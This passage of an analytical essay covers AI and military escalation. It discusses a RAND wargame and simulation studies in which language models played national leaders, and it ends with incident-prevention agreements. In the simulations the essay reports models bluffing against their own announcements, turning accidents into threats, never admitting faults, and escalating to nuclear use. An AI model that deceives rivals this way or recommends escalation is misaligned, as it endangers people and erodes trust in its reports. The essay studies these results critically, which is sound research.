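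If Belarus was right about the jamming, Polish leaders saw the drones as a Russian test of NATO when Moscow had not meant to send any signal. Such a mistake does not require artificial intelligence. Johnson's claim that existing theories no longer apply therefore seems too strong, since the theory of inadvertent and accidental escalation already covers a stray drone that a rival mistakes for a message.

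His concern about machines reading signals is harder to check against the incident, because in Poland people made the important decisions. The operational commander authorised the use of missiles, and politicians chose consultations over retaliation. They also had time, because the drones were slow and mostly harmless. An automated system responding to faster weapons might have to act on the first radar tracks, which would show how many drones were coming and from where, but not that most of them were empty.

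Johnson also concedes that uncertainty about a rival's machines could help keep the peace by making governments more cautious. Rubio showed some caution after the Polish incident when he held back from judging Russia's intentions. But despite the uncertainty, NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border, where they were likely to meet the next group of Russian drones.

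## Simulated crises with autonomous weapons and language models

People made the important decisions over Poland. As far as anyone outside government knows, machines on both sides have not yet made such decisions in any crisis, so researchers have had to simulate one. RAND asked people to play out a conflict between states with autonomous forces. Other researchers have put language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the role of national leaders.

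Neither games with human players nor simulations with language models can show how likely a war is. Human players can make moves that the game's designers had not thought of, but running a game many times is expensive. Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, but their choices depend heavily on how the crisis is described to them.

### RAND's war game

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described their game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It takes place in a future East Asia that China dominates, while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. All of them have autonomous weapons. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale by 2020, so the players had to imagine how the forces would behave.

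China left many battlefield decisions to artificial intelligence but had crews aboard much of its fleet. On the other side, the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions but relied more on uncrewed forces.

According to an account from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's first move was to announce that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. American and Japanese warships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully automatic settings, and China only watched.

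Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

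The Americans could not tell whether the lone destroyer was a warning, the start of something larger or just a bad plan. China apparently did not mean to confuse them, whereas the Pentagon had hoped in October 1969 that radio silence would puzzle the Soviets.

The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This resembles throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. But China did not react to the automatic missile defences, and a real Chinese commander probably could not have seen the setting.

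Both sides found it easy to attack machines. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Leys expected clashes between machines to be more frequent but less dangerous. In this game, those clashes led directly to a dangerous one because China still had people at sea.

RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when those roles are reversed. But the allies, who had the safer arrangement, spent the wargame reacting to China. A government could reasonably conclude that it should hand more decisions to machines to keep the initiative.

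The evidence about speed is thinner. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the Sasakawa account doesn't clearly show when this happened. The allies sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which sounds like a deliberate human choice. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, but it presents this as an implication for deterrence rather than an event in the game.

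This was one game with one group of players. Another group might not have responded to the loss of the cargo ship, and then nobody would have died.

### What the flash crash explains

Wong's team asked whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. Leys and others often cite the stock market because it is a real example of something similar.

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Regulators traced the crash partly to one investor's program, which was selling a huge number of futures contracts in proportion to the recent volume of trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading in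 the contracts for five seconds. Economists still argue about how much each cause contributed.

Nobody had planned a crash. The seller wanted to get rid of the contracts, the fast traders wanted to avoid holding them for long, and each program did roughly what its owner had asked.

Two military programs could do the same. Suppose one answers any hostile move with a move 10% stronger, and its rival answers with one 20% stronger. Either program would look restrained in a test against an opponent that doesn't escalate. Against each other, they would escalate by 32% a round, reaching about sixteen times the starting level after ten rounds. If officers had to approve every step, ten rounds might take days, and somebody would probably ask what was going on, but at one round a second the exchange would take ten seconds, which is too short for anyone to step in.

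*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the fear that artificial intelligence could cause "flash wars" in this way. The comparison with trading is imperfect. An exchange can halt every program that trades on it, and nobody has that power over two hostile militaries. But ships and missiles take time to move, so a battle can't speed up as freely as trading does. The comparison probably works best for cyberattacks and electronic jamming, where both attack and defence are software.

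### Language models as national leaders

In RAND's game, people had to guess what machines would do. With language models, researchers can watch a machine choose.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of a world with eight invented nations. One language model played all eight in each simulation, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

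All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and with no predictable pattern. Most escalated even when the simulation began peacefully. The models tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

Those models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models in a game with many more opportunities to bluff. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The two players in each game led fictional nuclear powers that closely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

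On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions.

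### Bluffing and unpredictability

Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other:

| Model | Wins against other models | Matched its announcement | Went further | Stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

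Claude's reliability varied with the stakes, which its overall figure doesn't show. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. It went further than announced in 70% of cases for actions scoring between 200 and 500, and in 60% for those above 500. Its rivals could see its recent record but did not adapt.

Of the three models, Gemini came closest to the madman strategy. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did. Rivals rated Gemini "not credible" more than twice as often as the other two, and it won the fewest games. This agrees with McManus's finding that seeming mad all the time rarely helps, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't confirm it.

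Some of Gemini's madness also came from Payne's briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and warned the other leader about this. A model that writes about exploiting its reputation for unpredictability is therefore partly following instructions. The footnote to one of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach attributes it to Claude playing the unpredictable leader.

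GPT-5.2 was unpredictable to its rivals in another way. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. By then, its rivals had often come to treat it as a bluffer. Nixon and Trump both gave their opponents deadlines, so it matters whether a deadline by itself makes a player more dangerous. Payne's games can't quite show this, because the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes.

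### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports nuclear use in 95% of the games. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only once by deliberate choice. Gemini made that choice on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive.

The 95% figure may be too high because Payne counts any action scoring 450 or more as nuclear use, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A model that made such a threat but never fired a weapon would apparently count as having used one.

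Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back off. The rival reduced its own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes signalling. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives a figure of 18% in the main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even the symbolic ones. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices, so a rival could hope for less violence but not for concessions.

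### When an action went further than the model chose

The accident rule is the part of Payne's study most relevant to telling a signal from a fault. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, including an alert or a show of force, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The model that had suffered the accident received notice of it, but its rival saw only the more extreme action.

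Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, and they could have done so in a public statement, but none ever did.

The rival models treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini described Claude as willing to "shatter international norms". Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

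It may not have been much of an error. Suppose a fault pushes one in ten of a state's nuclear moves beyond what the state announced. If the state also exceeds its announcements on purpose 60% of the time, roughly as Claude did at the highest levels, only 4% of its moves go too far because of a fault alone. A rival who sees the state exceed an announcement should then put the chance that only a fault was responsible at about 6%. If the state exceeds its announcements on purpose only 5% of the time, that chance is about 66%.

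Gemini complained that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns, which a single accident can't explain. Payne quotes several such judgements but does not count how often rivals considered that a move might be a malfunction, or compare their reactions to accidents with their reactions to deliberate surprises, so the evidence that models misread accidents is only suggestive. The pattern Gemini described gives a firmer reason to worry about deliberate unpredictability, because a leader who often does more than he says will have trouble persuading anyone that a dangerous move he didn't intend was a malfunction.

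Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had opened "a 'madman' window", because its rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. In another game, Gemini's rival mistakenly believed that Gemini was reckless, and Gemini planned to use that belief to secure the territory it had gained. These moves began as faults but also became signals when the players used them as threats.

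GPT-5.2's longest bluff ended in the worst accident, in a game against Gemini where defeat meant the overthrow of the government. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional offensive. On turn 19, it both announced and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule moved the action up three steps, to an attack on cities. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack and had written that its opponent was bluffing.

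Gemini had therefore misread an honest announcement as a bluff, and the actual attack was much worse than the one GPT-5.2 had announced. The game ended on that turn, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain. Several of the paper's own footnotes mistakenly say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out nuclear war, although the main text makes clear that it did not.

No model ever admitted to an accident, so the games can't show whether a rival would have believed such an admission. An experimenter could easily test this by making one side admit to an accident.

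### The same question, different answers

A language model is also hard for a rival to predict because it may not give the same answer twice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models to respond to a military crisis in their own words. The answers differed much more than a change of wording would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent. All the models were more consistent when asked how to respond to a specific incident, probably because there were fewer sensible options.

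*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, several of them newer than Payne's, on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. In these, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and had to choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to each model five times.

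All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of its questions and Gemini on 13%. Part of the variation is by design, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and left the models' usual randomness on. Turning the randomness down would probably make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

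Language models would therefore be poorly suited to automating nuclear threats of the kind that Schwartz and Horowitz studied, because even the owner may not know how the model will respond when someone does what the threat was meant to deter.

The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on how the scenario was worded. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect their real policies, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But an American analyst who used such a model to imagine what North Korea might do could expect more nuclear threats than North Korea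 would actually make.

Jensen and colleagues also describe a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It's hard to see why a sound strategic judgement would depend on the language.

### Do the rules of the game cause the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, raise the most serious doubt about Payne's results. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue, and let AI players write their own moves and set their own aims. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

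League and Dawson suggest that the escalation in earlier studies may come from the goals researchers set rather than from the models. They had only a few runs of each version, and admit that they can't tell whether the goal or the freedom to write moves made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

Payne's rules seem to encourage escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. A player that makes concessions while its rival attacks will lose, so it is less surprising that no player made any. In the scenario about regime survival, the players are even told that "all options must be considered".

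The rules can't fully explain the escalation, however. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute about alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Under the same rules and in the same kind of dispute, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

Jensen and colleagues found that every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, whereas Payne counted nuclear use in 95% of games. Part of this gap arises because each game includes many choices. Payne's games had two players and averaged almost 16 turns, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from players provoking each other, from the scoring rules, and from counting threats as use.

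Models may also be repeating their training data. In Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne's two leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, so the models could have been drawing on the large literature on Cold War strategy. Payne replies that the same briefing produced very different behaviour in different models, and that the real Cold War crises ended without nuclear use. That is a fair answer to the charge that the models were copying history, but they could still have been copying strategists, who wrote a great deal about limited nuclear war.

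### From players to advisers

People in a war game know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis. The lack of real stakes matters less for a language model, because it would not be in danger either way. It might still behave differently in a real crisis, with real intelligence reports, stricter instructions and a human questioning its advice.

In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, so nobody knows whether five experts would agree with each other more often than five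 runs of a model do.

No state is known to let a language model command its forces. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their count includes Russia, but Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such public commitment.

According to Rivera and colleagues, by 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict, and Palantir and Scale AI were building decision systems around such models for the US government. In 2026 Payne describes AI as already in military use for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. Jensen and colleagues, some of whom work for Scale AI, write that language models in particular are entering defence work. These statements are general, and none of the studies documents a crisis in which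 a model's advice changed what a government did.

Because of automation bias, a model's advice can do harm even if no machine has authority to fire. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of their answers about escalation. A leader who received one of those answers in a crisis might treat it as a carefully considered judgment, even though the same model might have advised restraint if asked again a minute later. Staff could expose some of this inconsistency by asking the question several times and showing the leader all of the answers.

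## Agreements that help rivals interpret military incidents

An aircraft that dives towards a rival's warship may be practising, making a threat or starting an attack. American and Soviet crews faced this problem for years before their governments agreed in 1972 on how ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons. Such an agreement could help a government explain a real accident, but it would do much less to restrain a government that benefits from keeping its rival in doubt.

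### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet forces often harassed each other at sea. Pilots flew low over ships, and captains deliberately bumped each other's ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes near the American carrier *Essex*, killing the bomber's crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Washington had already proposed talks, and Moscow accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement because they treated the problem as a practical one and avoided publicity.

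Under the agreement, ships had to keep far enough apart to avoid collisions and stay clear of carriers that were launching or recovering aircraft. A ship could follow another to watch it, but not so closely as to endanger it. Crews had to use recognised signals when they manoeuvred near each other. They could not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto a ship's bridge. Each government normally had to give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Governments also had to report incidents through naval attachés.

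The ban on mock attacks probably did the most to make behaviour easier to interpret. A captain learns little from an attack run on his ship if a rival's pilots regularly practise them, but he has more reason to take it seriously if the practice runs have stopped. However, the rules did not require either government to explain its intentions. The agreement would still have allowed an American destroyer to follow a Soviet merchant ship, as one did in October 1969, as long as it kept its distance.

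Delegations from the two navies met every year to review incidents. In April 1980 the Americans complained of eight incidents involving the *Harlan County*, a landing ship they had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review, which was already awkward because the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser talked the Pentagon out of postponing by arguing that the review was the place to seek redress and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish outings, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

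The reviews continued through the tensions of 1983 and stayed cordial. That year the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also responded to Soviet complaints by changing how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

### Whether incidents fell

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He also gives it part of the credit for the lack of a serious incident during the 1973 Middle East war, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean and the United States went to DEFCON 3.

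Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving in 1972, so some of the decline in incidents might have happened without the agreement. The changes Lehman described are better evidence than the totals because they followed specific complaints. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's diplomacy, but he admitted that the Americans had changed their behaviour.

The rules could not stop a government that wanted to intimidate its rival. Soviet ships bumped American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The navies still kept meeting, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) describes a review in Moscow that July.

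### An agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an autonomous incidents agreement. Governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those already in the field, and would notify each other in ways that keep an accident from escalating. He doesn't draft the rules, but a version close to the 1972 agreement might set minimum distances for armed drones, require notice of tests and name an office to call when a drone strays.

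Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and accepts that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. A government can't easily prove how it has set its software. But a rival can use radar to record how close a drone came and whether it turned back, and can check whether its owner had given notice. Governments could therefore regulate what drones do without inspecting their code, as the naval negotiators of 1972 did for captains without inspecting their orders. The yearly reviews could then compare each state's notices with how its drones had behaved. Past behaviour would be a weaker guide than it was with warships, though, because a software update can change how a whole fleet of drones behaves overnight.

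Pedrozo opposed an agreement with China modelled on the 1972 one, partly because that agreement covered only armed forces, whereas Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. This objection applies strongly to drones, because a government could avoid an autonomous incidents agreement by giving its drones to a coastguard or a fishing company. Pedrozo also thought an agreement would give undue prestige to a navy much weaker than America's. That objection is much less convincing now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service then and now has three.

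### When artificial intelligence threatens stability

In the same article, Horowitz argues that whether artificial intelligence would make nuclear war more likely depends mainly on whether a state is confident that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. A confident state has little reason to trust unreliable software with warnings or launches, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first strike may accept the risk. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

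The danger also changes as people get used to a technology. At first they tend to trust it too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it didn't flag and following its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

After some failures, people may trust the technology too little. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available, and a modern military might ignore software that could expose a false alarm. With more experience, people's expectations come closer to what the technology can do, and Horowitz thinks the technology is safest at this stage.

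He also thinks some fears are exaggerated. Faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think. To destroy a rival's mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, which is hard even with excellent software.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test these claims. His main factor, a government's confidence that it can retaliate, may also change. If a government believes, even wrongly, that a rival's software can find its submarines, it may lose that confidence and automate more of its own forces. Experience may not bring safety if militaries keep replacing their software, since each new system could restart the cycle of overconfidence.

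### What governments have promised so far

Governments have made several promises about military artificial intelligence, but most have little legal force:

| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the use of nuclear weapons | A political pledge with no inspections |
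| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Artificial intelligence should not weaken the requirement for human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision | A statement of policy in American law, with no penalties |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Responsible use of military artificial intelligence in general | Sixty states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia, and it is not binding |
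| Decision in Geneva, November 2026 | Rules on lethal autonomous weapons | Two years of drafting lie ahead, with the legal force undecided |

The first two measures concern nuclear weapons. A government that kept such a promise could not make the fully automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on MPs. It could still let a language model advise its leader or let a conventional drone choose its own targets.

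Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not define "major", and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

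ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This is the closest thing yet to Horowitz's proposal. But Bessent said the channel was for prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, which may not include weapons. In mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

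In Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on 21 November to begin the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most parties wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the parties decide by consensus. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

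The delegates have some agreed text to work from. *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), includes a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons close to the Pentagon's. But when the experts met in September 2026, Turkey said for the record that the elements they had agreed so far created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

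The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the drafting to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only restricts. Even a strong treaty of that kind might not help a government work out why a lawful drone had crossed its border. A rule requiring weapons to shut down when they lose contact would help more, since it would stop Leys's submersibles from continuing to attack after a ceasefire.

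### How much a report of an accident would prove

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 12% chance that a rival's drones crossed the border because of a malfunction. Under the two states' incidents agreement, a state whose drones malfunctioned reports it promptly 90% of the time. If a state that sent its drones deliberately would falsely claim a malfunction half the time, a report raises the officer's estimate only to about 20%. If the yearly reviews made false reports embarrassing enough that such a state did so only 10% of the time, a report would raise the estimate to 55%.

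The agreement would also change what the officer concludes if no report comes. Her estimate would fall from 12% to below 3% in both cases. That would be reasonable if the owner knew where its drones were, but the owner might not have noticed yet that they had strayed. A rule that makes honest reports more believable can therefore make a delay in reporting dangerous, so both governments would need to allow time for a report before drawing conclusions.

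An agreement of this kind would not have made the October 1969 alert clearer. Nixon could have explained the alert over the hotline, which had linked Washington and Moscow since 1963, but he wanted Soviet leaders to wonder what it was for. Similarly, if Russia sent its drones into Poland to test NATO, it would have used a reporting channel mainly to repeat its denials.

### What states could disclose without giving away secrets

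Governments have good reasons to keep some details of their weapons unclear, because doubt can deter a rival from probing and secrecy makes a weapon harder to deceive. Horowitz adds that sharing information might help a rival make its own systems more reliable, and therefore more effective. He expects the United States to be especially cautious about sharing information with China.

These objections are stronger against disclosing how a weapon works than against disclosing what it is about to do. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of long-range missile tests, without sharing the missiles' designs. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, find that modest, clearly defined launch-notification agreements between two states have proved durable and successful. Similar notices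 for autonomous weapons might look like this:

| What a state could disclose | How it would help a rival | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The dates and area of a test | It would be less likely to mistake the test for an attack | The purpose and results |
| A distance within which armed machines may fire | Its crews would know how far away to stay | The true range of the sensors and weapons, if the announced distance is larger |
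| How long a machine can operate after losing contact | It would know when attacks should stop after a ceasefire | How the machine navigates and communicates |
| The loss of a machine, with its last position and course | It could avoid the machine, and would have a reason to doubt that an attack was deliberate | The cause of the failure |

If a state warned that its machines *may* fire within a certain distance, a rival would know how to stay safe but not exactly what would happen if it came closer. That uncertainty would keep some of its deterrent value.

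Other disclosures would carry greater risks. If a rival knew how long a machine could operate without contact, it could jam the signal and wait that long. If the rival knew where a lost underwater drone was, it might seize the drone, as China seized an American one in 2016. Governments would therefore probably try to exclude their underwater drones from an agreement.
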